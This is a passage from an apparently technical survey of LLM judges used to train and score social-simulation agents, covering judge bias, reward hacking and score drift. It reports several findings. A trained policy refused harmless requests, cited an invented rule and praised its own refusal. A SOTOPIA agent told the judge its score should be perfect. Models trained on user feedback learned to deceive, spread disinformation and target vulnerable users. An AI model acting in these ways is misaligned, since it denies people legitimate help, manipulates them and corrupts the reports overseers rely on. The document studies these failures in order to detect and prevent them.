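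Adjusting scores to match human ones similarly reduces one kind of error while increasing another. In Sunkavalli's study, with a pass mark of 600, one harsh judge wrongly failed 56 percent of all essays. Correcting its average with 100 human-scored essays reduced this share to 10 percent but raised the share of wrongly passed essays from 1 to 16 percent. Such a correction would matter for a rule that cancels the reward when the score for keeping secrets falls below a threshold. It would do nothing for ordinary GRPO, where constant offsets cancel out. It also can't recover a leak that the judge missed. To catch such leaks, it would make more sense to have the judge quote every sentence that reveals something private before it scores this dimension.

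High scores also cause ties, which weaken the training signal. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on answers to 5,000 prompts and found high ratings overall, small differences between better and worse answers, and frequent ties.

A bias toward agreeable talk is harder to separate from good judgement, since courtesy is part of social skill. JudgeBiasBench includes a sycophancy test in which the worse answer agrees with the user or flatters them. The four strongest general-purpose judges it tested changed between 8.1 and 14.8 percent of their correct verdicts, and two small Qwen models changed about 27 percent. A social judge isn't the person being flattered, so these figures may not apply to it. In a more relevant experiment by Samanta and colleagues, judges preferred group conversations that included an agent with the manner of a commercial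 assistant.

Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4, when playing a character, repeated the other character's point before answering. When two characters disagreed about music, it proposed that each choose a few songs. People usually answered directly and kept pursuing their goals. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback made GPT-4 overly helpful. A judge with similar training might well wrongly score this habit as social skill under relationship or believability.

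To check whether the judge counts manners towards the goal score, we can rewrite the buyer's turns in a plainer but still polite style, without changing any offer or argument, and score both versions. If the goal score falls, the judge is counting them. A fall in the relationship score is harder to interpret, and people would have to rate both versions to show how large it should be.

### Which character comes first

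In SOTOPIA, the two characters take turns in a fixed order, so the same role always opens the conversation. The evidence that order affects judges comes from a different task, choosing between two answers. When Zhou, Huang and colleagues moved the worse answer to the first position, DeepSeek-R1 changed 7.9 percent of its correct verdicts, Kimi K2 25.4 percent and Qwen3-8B 45.8 percent. Rerunning a judge won't reveal position bias, since the two judges with severe position bias in Norman and colleagues' study were also highly repeatable.

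We can measure a judge's order bias in SOTOPIA by scoring the same transcript twice, swapping the order in which the prompt introduces the characters and asks for their scores. If coming first adds $o$ points and coming second subtracts $o$, averaging each character's two scores removes the bias exactly, but it takes twice as many judge calls. Comparing the average scores of first and second speakers wouldn't measure this bias, because opening a negotiation can be a real advantage or disadvantage. For example, a buyer who names a price first may get a worse deal.

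This is probably unnecessary for GRPO when the policy plays the same role throughout a group, because every sample gets the same bonus. The bias matters more when a score cut-off determines which episodes are kept for training, or when a reward depends on which of the two characters scored higher.

Statements about a character's identity can also affect a judge. In JudgeBiasBench, adding a sentence such as "I am a woman" before the better answer made general-purpose judges change 8.9 to 22.0 percent of their correct verdicts. For reward models the range was 15.2 to 35.2 percent, and for statements about race it was 18.0 to 55.0 percent. SOTOPIA's characters have genders and backgrounds, and mentioning them can be in character. If a reward model showed the same bias in SOTOPIA, it would teach the policy to avoid such remarks.

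### Knowing how the conversation ended

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites a similar effect in LLMs that compared clinical timelines. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes a related fault called "fallacy oversight", in which a judge may ignore faulty reasoning when the final answer is right. Zhou, Huang and colleagues classify this as a lack of ability rather than a bias, but it would still lead a judge to overrate a buyer who argued badly and got a good result by luck.

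Whether the ending should influence a turn's score depends on whether the score measures contribution or quality. The seller's response is evidence of how much an offer contributed to the sale, but mostly irrelevant to whether the offer was polite or in character.

Direct attribution, which multiplies each turn's importance by the episode's goal score, can count the outcome twice if the judge rates turns as more important when the episode ends well. Suppose the same argument appears in a failed sale with a goal score of 3 and a successful one with a score of 9. If the judge gives it an importance of 0.67 in both, the rewards are 2 and 6. If the good ending leads the judge to raise the importance to 1, the second reward becomes 9, which is 4.5 times the first instead of 3 times. The higher importance may be partly justified, because an argument can work on one seller and not on another.

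Telling the judge the final score before it rates the turns could bias its ratings further. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives an example from a technical task. A judge that could inspect the database confirmed that all 200 rows had been transferred correctly, but a false note from a supposed expert still lowered its score from 0.99 to 0.70 and made it fail the work.

We can easily test whether knowing the outcome changes how a judge scores dialogue. We take the first half of a chair sale, attach a successful ending to one copy and a failed ending to another, and ask the judge to score the politeness and believability of only the early turns, which are the same in both. Any consistent difference comes from knowledge of the outcome. A third copy with no ending would show whether success raises the scores or failure lowers them.

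Hiding the ending from the judge removes the bias, but it also removes useful evidence, and Yu and colleagues' policy did much worse without hindsight labels. A compromise is to score social rules and believability by showing the judge each turn with only the dialogue before it, and to estimate each turn's contribution in a separate call with the full transcript.

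## Optimising agents against the judge

Reward hacking means raising a score without a matching improvement in the quality it stands for. Our buyer would earn a higher goal score by learning to get the chair for 82 dollars instead of 85. If it still pays 85 but learns to finish with "That's exactly what I came for", and the judge adds a point for this, it has hacked the reward.

A judge can be good enough for reporting and still fail as a training target, because training reinforces replies that the judge overrates. Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the judge give a 9 where the reply deserves a 6. This raises the average score by only 0.003 points, so it would hardly affect a leaderboard, and a comparison with human ratings of a few hundred replies would probably miss it. But in training, every sample with the phrase gets a large advantage, so the phrase appears in more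 groups and is reinforced more often.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) distinguishes between the errors a judge makes from the start and those that training exploits. The researchers trained a policy on maths problems with an LLM judge as the only reward. They counted a flaw as exploited only if the share of wrong answers it let past the judge was at least 5 percentage points above its starting level at two evaluations in a row.

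Their checks also show that a policy must encounter a flaw before it can learn to exploit it. They built one judge to accept every answer that the policy left unboxed (a box normally marks the final answer). When they seeded the policy with this behaviour, it began exploiting the flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such samples. Without seeding, it produced only five unboxed answers in 76,800 samples and never exploited the flaw.

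### How much pressure each use applies

Some uses of a judge's scores can amplify a rare flaw more than others. Keeping only the top fifth of conversations can make any kind of conversation at most five times as common. Choosing the best of 16 drafts can make a kind of reply at most 16 times as common, so a phrase that occurs once in 1,000 replies would appear in at most 1.6 percent of the chosen ones. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. A few hundred updates can make a rare phrase appear in every reply.

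Selection also exaggerates gains when the judge is merely noisy. Suppose the drafts' deserved scores and the judge's noise both have a standard deviation of 1 point. The best-scoring of 16 drafts will then score about 2.5 points above the average draft, but only half of that lead will be deserved. That draft is still better than average, so this noise makes results look too good without pushing the policy in the wrong direction.

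Yu and colleagues used each of their reward models in two ways, to pick among the behaviour-cloned policy's replies (best-of-N) and for full training. The table compares the resulting goal scores on SOTOPIA-hard. Behaviour cloning alone scored 6.76.

| Reward model | Best-of-N | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, scaled attribution | 7.20 | 6.74 |
| Goal, singular attribution | 7.07 | 6.64 |
| Knowledge, direct | 7.04 | 6.93 |
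| Believability, direct | 7.01 | 6.93 |
| Goal, direct | 6.97 | 7.21 |
| Goal, knowledge and relationship, direct | 6.85 | 7.81 |
| Relationship, direct | 6.83 | 7.24 |
| Goal, uniform attribution | 6.79 | 5.61 |

The rankings after training and under best-of-N selection are almost exact opposites, except that the uniform rule came last in both. Some of this must be chance, since the best-of-N scores all lie within 0.41 points of one another. But the combined reward's result is harder to attribute to chance, because it leads by 0.57 points after training and is nearly last in selection.

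One innocent explanation is that a smooth reward may be poor at picking one reply from a handful but still point in the right direction on average over thousands of updates. Alternatively, training may have moved the policy towards replies that the judge overrates and that the starting policy would hardly ever write, so best-of-N couldn't select them. Consistent with this, the combined policy's turns became twice as long in training, and it leaked more secrets (-0.26 on the hard scenarios, against -0.01 when the same reward model only selected replies). Either way, best-of-N predicts the results of training poorly. A researcher who relied on it would have chosen the scaled rule, which made the policy no better than behaviour cloning.

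### A gap between the judge and people

Filtering applies the least pressure of the three, but in *SOTOPIA-π* it was enough to make the judge's scores diverge from human ratings, the first clear case of this in social simulation. Wang, Yu and colleagues wanted to bring Mistral-7B, a small open model, up to GPT-4's level. GPT-4 wrote 100 new scenarios for each round of training, and ten pairs of characters played each one.

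In the behaviour-cloning stage, GPT-4 played both characters and scored how well each achieved its goal. For every scenario and role, the researchers kept the two best-scoring conversations, plus any others that passed a threshold based on average scores. Mistral then learned to imitate them. In the self-reinforcement stage, Mistral played both characters and learned from the 20 percent of its conversations that GPT-4 scored highest. The best policy came from behaviour cloning followed by self-reinforcement.

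GPT-4 and human raters then scored the same 28 conversations per model on hard scenarios, with GPT-3.5 as the partner. The last column gives the correlation between GPT-4's goal scores and the human raters'.

| Model | GPT-4's score | People's score | Gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B before training | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
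| Behaviour cloning only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| Both stages | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 | 0.58 |

Wang, Yu and colleagues found that the small model almost matched GPT-4 in the LLM judge's scores but was still about a point behind in human ratings. They concluded that LLM judges overestimate agents trained specifically for social interaction.

Much of the improvement was real. Human raters scored the trained model 1.40 points higher on the goal, compared with the judge's 2.46. They also scored it 2.05 points higher on believability and 1.91 higher on relationship, although the filter had used neither dimension.

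Most of the gap between the judge's scores and human scores appeared during behaviour cloning, which raised the judge's scores by 1.57 points but human scores by only 0.66. Self-reinforcement then raised them by 0.89 and 0.74 respectively. The judge filtered the data in both stages, so filtering alone doesn't explain the difference between them. Perhaps a small model picks up GPT-4's manner more easily than its bargaining skill, and GPT-4 as judge rewards that manner.

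People's scores for the partner fit this explanation. When GPT-4 played, people gave it 5.25 and its partner 3.64. When the trained model played, they gave it 4.29 and its partner 5.55, so it did more for its partner's goal than for its own. Wang, Yu and colleagues read the partner's higher scores as a sign that the two sides reached agreement more often. They may well be right, but agreeable talk would also raise the partner's scores, and judges seem to score such talk higher.

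The near-tie with GPT-4 was partly luck. On a larger set of 140 conversations, the judge gave the trained model 5.34 and GPT-4 5.92. The difference between the two models' human ratings was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The growing gap between the judge's scores and human ratings is stronger evidence, because both cover the same conversations.

### The case that reinforcement learning produced real gains

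Yu and colleagues applied much more optimisation pressure and concluded that their improvement did not come from reward hacking. They define reward hacking as improvement that is confined to one partner, is tied to one judge or fails to carry over to people, and they argue that their gains hold with five partners, five judges and human raters.

They also point out that their 7-billion-parameter policy outscored GPT-4o as a player, 7.17 to 6.97, which it could not have done by imitating GPT-4o alone. This is a fair answer to the objection that the policy merely copies GPT-4o, but it doesn't rule out reward hacking, since a policy that had learned to exploit GPT-4o as a judge would also outscore GPT-4o as a player.

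**Human raters.** The annotators who scored 28 conversations for each policy did not know which method had produced which one.

| Policy | GPT-4o's score | People's score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the SOTOPIA-π method | 6.84 | 5.41 | 0.674 |
| Goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 0.754 |
| Goal, knowledge and relationship | 7.81 | 5.89 | 0.866 |

People and the judge rank the three policies in the same order. Moving to the goal reward raised the judge's scores by 0.37 points and people's by 0.39. Adding knowledge and relationship to the reward raised the judge's scores by another 0.60 points but people's by only 0.09. Over both steps, people's scores rose about half as much as the judge's.

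The rise in correlation between the judge's scores and people's is the best evidence that the policy did not exploit the judge. A policy that fooled the judge in only some conversations should lower the correlation, as happened in *SOTOPIA-π*. However, correlation ignores a constant offset, so it would miss an exploit that added about the same amount to every conversation's score. With only 28 conversations per policy, the rise could also be due to chance.

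The same small sample limits the criticism. If goal scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two policies has a standard error of about 0.53. The true human gain from the last step could then be anywhere from about -1 to +1.1, a range that includes the judge's gain of 0.60. The judge's averages also appear to come from the full set of about 140 conversations instead of the 28 that people read. About 200 human-rated conversations per policy would reduce the standard error to 0.2, enough to distinguish 0.60 from zero. Publishing the human scores for behaviour cloning would also help, because it is the baseline for most of the paper's other comparisons. The annotation plan included that policy, but the results omit it.

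**Partners.** The next table shows goal scores on SOTOPIA-hard with each partner, all from GPT-4o as judge.

| Partner | Behaviour cloning | Goal reward | Combined reward | Combined reward's gain over behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-cloned model | 6.76 | 7.21 | 7.75 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | 5.91 | 6.57 | 7.39 | 1.48 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.88 | 6.80 | 7.64 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.00 | 5.57 | 6.38 | 0.38 |
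| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.54 | 6.61 | 6.71 | 0.17 |

The combined policy beats behaviour cloning with every partner, but with Claude it scores only 0.17 points higher and has a lower average over all seven dimensions (3.24 against 3.35). With GPT-4o as the partner, the same policy scores 7.39 here but 7.17 in the paper's main results, a difference larger than its gain with Claude. The policy trained on the goal alone does worse than behaviour cloning with two of the five partners.

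These results concern agents exploiting a simulated partner, which is a different problem from exploiting the judge. If a seller gives in to anyone who repeats an offer three times, a buyer that learns to repeat itself gets a better price, and the judge is right to score it highly. Changing partners tests for this flaw in the seller, but GPT-4o judged the conversations with all five partners, so the test can't show whether the agent exploited the judge.

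Average utterance length rose from 37 words with behaviour cloning to 52 with the goal reward and 77 with the combined reward. Conversations also grew from 14 turns to almost 20. Yu and colleagues were checking for a known failure in which trained agents fall back on short, templated replies. They present the increases as a good result and interpret the longer turns as richer contributions.

The check rules out that collapse, but it can't detect padding. People who played SOTOPIA used about 17 words per turn, so training moved the policy further from human conversation while its believability score stayed at 9.01. A length bias of 0.027 points per word would explain the policy's entire gain over behaviour cloning. Nobody has measured this judge's length bias on this task, and it may be close to zero. Scoring padded copies, as described earlier, would measure it.

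All five judges, which come from four different developers, prefer the combined policy, so this preference is unlikely to result from an error peculiar to GPT-4o. It could still result from an error that all five judges share.

### Exploits that carry over to other judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a policy that earned undeservedly high scores from judges it had never trained against. The tasks were ordinary chatbot instructions, not social episodes. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the reference judge. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, then supplied the rewards for GRPO. The reference judge periodically scored the policy on 1,000 new instructions.

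Some of the small judges gave a score directly. Others, called reasoning judges, wrote out their reasoning first, and had learned to do this by imitating the reference judge's reasoning.

Training against direct judges led to reward hacking. The training judge's scores climbed, mostly to the maximum of 9, while the reference judge's scores rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. With 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores kept rising too, so training appeared to succeed.

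The best-scoring policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse harmless requests, cite an invented rule against them and add text praising the refusal. It did this in all 100 examples the researchers inspected. The judge's prompt already included an instruction to mark down outputs designed to win a high score, and further rewrites of the prompt to target this pattern didn't help.

The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a benchmark with different instructions, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a baseline model's. The policy scored 89.6 percent on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 percent. Policies based on the two other starting models scored lower.

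This shows that agreement between judges can't rule out reward hacking. But Yu and colleagues have stronger evidence than one successful transfer. Their judges come from more developers, whereas the reference judge and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI and may share a weakness. Their published conversations also read like ordinary talk. If their policy exploits its judge, it does so through something subtle, such as length or warmth.

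Liu, Yu and colleagues also show that a judge's agreement with a reference, measured before training, predicts little about the judge's effect in training. The table gives this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

| Judge used for training | Agreement before training | Reference judge's scores during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, direct | 0.878 | Fall as hacking sets in |
| Qwen3-14B, direct, with a rubric for each instruction | 0.897 | Fall as hacking sets in |
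| Qwen3-8B, reasoning not copied from the reference judge | 0.860 | Fall as hacking sets in |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 0.859 | Keep rising |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 0.893 | Keep rising |

The judge with the lowest agreement was one of those that appeared to succeed, even though the judge with the highest agreement was one of those that failed. Agreement is measured on existing answers, so it doesn't cover kinds of answer that appear later. The small judges probably picked up the reference judge's blind spots by copying its reasoning, so the policy ended up exploiting both the small judges and the reference judge.

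### Early stopping and penalties for change

One defence is to stop training when scores from a held-out judge, one not used in training, start to fall. This would have worked with the direct judges, where the reference judge's scores had a clear peak. With the reasoning judges, it would have kept the most deceptive version of the policy, because that version scored highest.

The shape of the curve was still a warning sign, since the reference judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, presumably when the policies discovered the trick. A sudden jump like that is a good reason to stop and read some transcripts. It also helps to use the held-out judge sparingly, because picking the best of 20 saved versions by its scores is itself a form of best-of-N selection.

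*SimHack* (2026) proposes a way to predict, before a training run starts, when reward hacking will begin. For each training prompt, it tracks the probability that the policy will answer correctly, hack the reward or do something else. It uses a few earlier runs to estimate how training changes these probabilities, then simulates the new run. This could help researchers decide when to check the run most carefully. But someone must recognise the hack in the earlier runs, so the method can't predict hacks that nobody has noticed.

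Another common defence is to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[x(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $x(y)$ is the judge's score for reply $y$, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the two policies are. The best possible policy under this objective is

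$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{x(y)/\beta}$$

If the phrase occurs in one reply in 1,000 and gains 3 points, and all other replies score the same, it ends up in 2 percent of replies with $\beta = 1$, 29 percent with $\beta = 0.5$ and 99 percent with $\beta = 0.25$. A strong penalty therefore limits the exploit, but it holds back real improvement just as much, because an equally rare good argument that gained the same 3 points would end up with the same shares.

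Liu, Yu and colleagues tried this with their largest direct judge, using penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. These weights are on a different scale from those in the example because GRPO standardises the scores. The policy hacked the reward at every weight. A penalty can still slow the hacking and leave more time to notice it, but it doesn't remove the need for a better reward.

### An exploited judge in SOTOPIA

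*OdysSim* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) reports reward hacking in SOTOPIA. The project trains models to simulate human behaviour, with a separate policy for each of 23 tasks. The SOTOPIA policy learned to insert remarks about the evaluation into the dialogue, such as a claim that the relationship score should be perfect. In the chair sale, the buyer might tell the seller that their friendship deserves full marks. The judge rewarded such remarks, though a human reader would find them bizarre.

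They added a second language model to detect such remarks and subtracted a penalty whenever it found one. The detected rate of hacking fell from 20–25 percent to nearly zero. However, the same detector seems to have supplied both the penalty and the measurement, so the policy could have given up the trick or learned to word it in ways the detector misses. Checking a sample with a different detector or a human reader could show which happened.

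The final model scored 49.2 on SOTOPIA-hard, compared with 32.4 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 31.9 for GPT-5.5. The test judge had the same configuration as the training judge, which is a reason to be cautious about such a large lead. Exploiting the judge probably doesn't explain most of it, though, because an earlier version trained only to imitate the project's collection of conversations, without any reward, already scored 45.6.

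The judge was GPT-5 nano, a small model, and a stronger one might have ignored the remarks. *RLSR* (2025) found that policies in formal reasoning tasks quickly learned to fool small judges with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations, while GPT-4o resisted. The paper suggests that judges may improve faster than the tricks against them, at least in formal reasoning. A strong judge can check a calculation itself, but it has no similar way to check whether two characters parted as friends. The refusals that fooled gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 also suggest that strength alone does not protect a judge outside formal reasoning.

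### When the goal is at fault

Some reward hacking would continue even with a perfect judge. Zhou, Sun and colleagues saw this in two other tasks, where the judge deducted points for each mistake in a simulated person's reply. In one of them, the judge counted mistakes correctly, but the policy learned to answer with little more than "I'm fine", because a reply that claims almost nothing contains almost no mistakes. The researchers replaced the error count with a rubric and, for that task, added rewards for matching the length and wording of real replies, and the policy stopped collapsing into near-empty answers.

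We can tell the two kinds of failure apart by asking whether a careful person following the same instructions would also have given the high score. If so, the instructions have to change; otherwise, a better judge would help.

| What the policy learned | Would a careful person give the same score? | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the judge what score to give | No | Judge |
| Refusing a harmless request and praising the refusal | No | Judge |
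| Saying almost nothing when mistakes cost points | Yes | Scoring rule |
| Inventing a rival dealer to get a lower price | Yes, for goal completion | Goal |

Rewards from simulated audiences can encourage bad behaviour. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In all three settings, bad behaviour rose by more than the models' success did.

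| Setting | Gain | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The side effects are measured as relative increases. The 188.6 percent rise means almost three times as much disinformation as before, which could still be a small share of posts if disinformation was rare to begin with. The side effects appeared even when the prompt told the models to stay truthful. The models were rewarded for extra sales but not for following that instruction.

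The reward counted the simulated audience's purchases, votes and clicks, so the audience made no error of judgement here. It may still be unrealistic, since real customers might check a claim that simulated ones believe, which would make the deception less effective. A reward based on the result of a game would avoid an LLM judge's errors, but it would also reward any deception that helped a player win.

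In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get positive feedback. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. This happened because the training rewarded users' approval, which can differ from their interests.

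Targeting of this kind is very hard to see in average scores, and a human audit has to be large enough to catch it. If 2 percent of conversations contain manipulation, a random sample of 28, the number that people read for each SOTOPIA policy, has a 57 percent chance of containing none. A sample needs 149 conversations for a 95 percent chance of including at least one manipulative conversation, and the reader still has to recognise it. Auditors can find more with the same effort by choosing conversations that show signs of changed behaviour, such as those whose scores rose most during training, those with unusually long turns, and those where the training judge and a held-out judge disagree.

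## Drift in what a score means

Drift is a change over time in what a given score means. Suppose the buyer's average goal score rises from 6 to 7 over a month of training. The buyer may have learned to bargain better, but the average would also rise with an unchanged buyer if the judge became more lenient or the sellers conceded more readily. The term "drift" covers at least five different problems.

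| What moves | Example from the chair sale |
|---|---|
| The judge | The provider updates the model, and an 85-dollar purchase that used to get a 7 now gets a 6 |
| The policy, away from the reward model's training data | The buyer starts making long speeches, which the reward model never learned to score |
| The partner | The seller is learning too and now holds out for 90 dollars, so an equally skilled buyer scores lower |
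| The judge's standard within a batch or conversation | The judge reads 25 sales in one prompt and marks an ordinary one down because it follows an excellent one |
| The normaliser | The judge's scores stay the same, but the constants that rescale them change |

### A new version of the judge

Five judges scored Yu and colleagues' policies, and their goal scores for the best one ranged from 7.35 to 8.25, which gives an idea of how much a change of judge could matter. Noise probably explains only part of that range, because two apparent repeat measurements in the same paper differ by 0.06 and 0.22 points.

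The difference between two judges' scores can vary with the policy being scored. GPT-4 and GPT-4o both give the behaviour-cloned policy 6.76, but GPT-4 scores the policy trained on the combined reward 0.44 points higher than GPT-4o does. A team that compared the two judges on conversations from the start of training would see no difference. If it then switched from GPT-4o to GPT-4 during the run, it would mistake the 0.44 points for progress.

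Updates within one product line can change scores even more. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had language models review submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. The share of papers rated worth accepting fell by 52 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5, and by 53 points between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Rerunning the same version on about 24 papers moved at most five across the acceptance threshold. Telling both Opus versions that about 30 percent of submissions are accepted did not eliminate the gap between them.

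Much of this change came from the written critiques. Guo removed the scores from the reviews and had both versions rate the same critiques. Replacing the older version's critiques with the newer version's lowered the acceptance share by 35 points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. A SOTOPIA judge also writes its reasoning before its score, so a new version might score more harshly because it lists more faults. Clearer instructions about the scale might not correct this.

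Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges on Portuguese essays and found that the average score moved by 19 to 133 points out of 1,000. Three of the newer judges were harsher and two were more lenient.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of change, using judges that scored research proposals. They affect GRPO very differently if one judge version scores the whole group.

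| Change | Example | Effect on GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| All scores shift together | Qwen 3.6 scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than Qwen 3.5 | None, because the shift cancels |
| The order changes | 39 percent of the top-ranked proposals changed between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, 35 points more than between two readings by one version | The policy learns different preferences |
| Scores bunch together | Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of proposals the same score | Most samples tie, so little training signal is left |

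PPO is less protected against a uniform shift, because its value network has learned to predict rewards on the old scale. If the judge suddenly started scoring one point lower, the baseline would be too high, and the advantages for most turns would be too low until the network adjusted.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from judging papers, proposals and essays. Results for dialogue show milder effects but only cover averages. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn dialogue, one judge's scores were 3 to 4 percentage points higher than the others', but the judges' rankings of the models correlated at 0.98 or more. *MindEval* (2025), which tests mental health support, also found similar rankings but different score distributions after changing the judge and the simulated patient.

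### A reward model left behind by the policy

A reward model's scores can drift even if the judge never changes, because the model is only accurate on dialogues like those it was trained on. Yu and colleagues trained their reward model once, on GPT-4o's conversations with itself. Their policy's utterances roughly doubled in length during training, so by the end the reward model was probably scoring utterances about twice as long as those in its training data.

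Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that more of the same data can't solve this. Let $L^{\pi}(\theta)$ be the average error of a reward model with weights $\theta$ on replies from policy $\pi$. With unlimited data from the starting policy $\pi_1$, training finds the weights $\theta^\circ$ that have the lowest error on that policy's replies. Later in the run, the policy has become $\pi_i$, and the best weights for its replies are $\theta^*$. By definition,

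$$L^{\pi_i}(\theta^\circ) \ge L^{\pi_i}(\theta^*)$$

A reward model's scores typically match human ratings only at the first step of policy training. The model can't reproduce people's preferences perfectly, so its own training makes it most accurate on the kinds of replies common in its data. As the policy moves away from those replies, the reward model's scores keep rising while human ratings level off or fall.

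They correct for this by retraining the reward model on the old labels, giving more weight to examples that the current policy is more likely to produce than the starting policy was. For a single labelled utterance $a$ after history $s$, the weight would be $\pi_i(a \mid s)/\pi_1(a \mid s)$. (They use pairs of replies, so they multiply two such ratios.) If the buyer now invents a rival dealer ten times as often as at the start, the labelled examples of that lie count ten times as much. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks without any new labels.

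Reweighting can't help with utterances missing from the old data, though. In a social simulation, the dialogue history also depends on the policy, so a full correction would have to multiply the ratios for all earlier turns. The resulting weights would vary so much that a few examples would dominate training.

An LLM judge probably makes it easier to label new conversations from the current policy and retrain the reward model on them. The retrained model copies the judge more closely, including any tendency to overrate the policy's new habits. Only human labels can correct that tendency. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a reward model that learns from human-labelled data before each policy update, because one trained only on early outputs may become miscalibrated.

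Regular updates don't guarantee stable training. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating the reward model and the policy, and reports that the performance of earlier algorithms of this type collapsed after a number of batches. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) describes the feedback loop involved, in which the policy generates the reward model's next training data. If our buyer starts every conversation with flattery, the new data will contain no plain openings, so the reward model will have little basis for learning whether flattery helps.

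Some researchers train the policy and the reward model together. *Cooper* (2025) updates both in the same training step, and *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also improves both. *OASES* (2026), a method for search agents, uses a single model as both policy and evaluator. But Cooper and OASES rely on reference answers, which don't exist for a quarrel between flatmates. A social judge that learned alongside the policy, without new human labels, could gradually give higher scores to the same behaviour, and the rise in rewards would look like progress.

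### Partners that learn too

Yu and colleagues' best policy scored from 6.38 to 7.75 depending on its partner, and its scores varied more across partners than across judges. A partner that changes during training could therefore shift the scores considerably.

OMAR, the method in *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), uses one model to play all the characters in a conversation. GPT-5 scores each character on the seven SOTOPIA dimensions at the end, and the model learns from every character's scores. Each update therefore changes the partner as well, so that a buyer who improves, for example, faces a seller who has also improved.

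Jiang and colleagues argue that even perfect training can't produce steadily rising scores in this setting, because one character's gain is the other's loss. This is true of the price, since a better buyer and a better seller may still settle on $85. But the claim is too strong for SOTOPIA as a whole, because both characters can learn something or improve their relationship. In one of the paper's examples, a seller who wants $2.00 a pound for apples offers a bulk price of $1.80 to a buyer who wants to pay $1.50, which could earn both of them partial credit. Self-play scores can therefore stay flat while a model improves, and a rise in scores may only mean that two copies of the model have adapted to each other's preferences.

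OMAR also can't use GRPO's normalisation, because the members of its group are the characters in one conversation. If the buyer scores 9 and the seller 3, normalising the pair gives +1 and -1. Scores of 6 and 5 give the same result, while a deal that earns both characters an 8 gives each of them 0. Jiang and colleagues call group-relative normalisation "ill-defined" here and use PPO instead.

To measure progress, the OMAR paper had the trained model hold 100 conversations with a frozen copy of the original model, and compared it with a model trained using Yu and colleagues' method. OMAR's model scored higher on every dimension reported. The paper leaves out secrets and financial benefit, where every model scored close to zero. The frozen partner makes the comparison much fairer, although GPT-5 models provided both the training reward and the test scores.

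### Shifts within a batch or a long conversation

Putting many items in one prompt saves money, but it can change the judge's verdicts. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) gave small open-weight models 2,000 items in random batches of 25. Reshuffling the items into new batches changed 11 to 22 percent of these models' decisions about harmful comments and short exam answers, and 6 to 15 percent of decisions by larger models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy against human labels hardly changed, so the usual checks would have missed the problem.

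Repeating a batch in nine different orders and taking a majority vote helped only partly, as more than half of the changed decisions remained. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time and caching the shared instructions, which offsets most of the extra cost. On the easy task of rating the sentiment of reviews, new batches changed fewer than 4 percent of decisions.

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, found that judges are stricter in some batches than in others. They estimate that a proposal Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts half the time in a typical batch has a 66 percent chance of acceptance in a batch one standard deviation more lenient. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figure is 75 percent. In GRPO, judging a whole group in one batch would cancel this difference in strictness.

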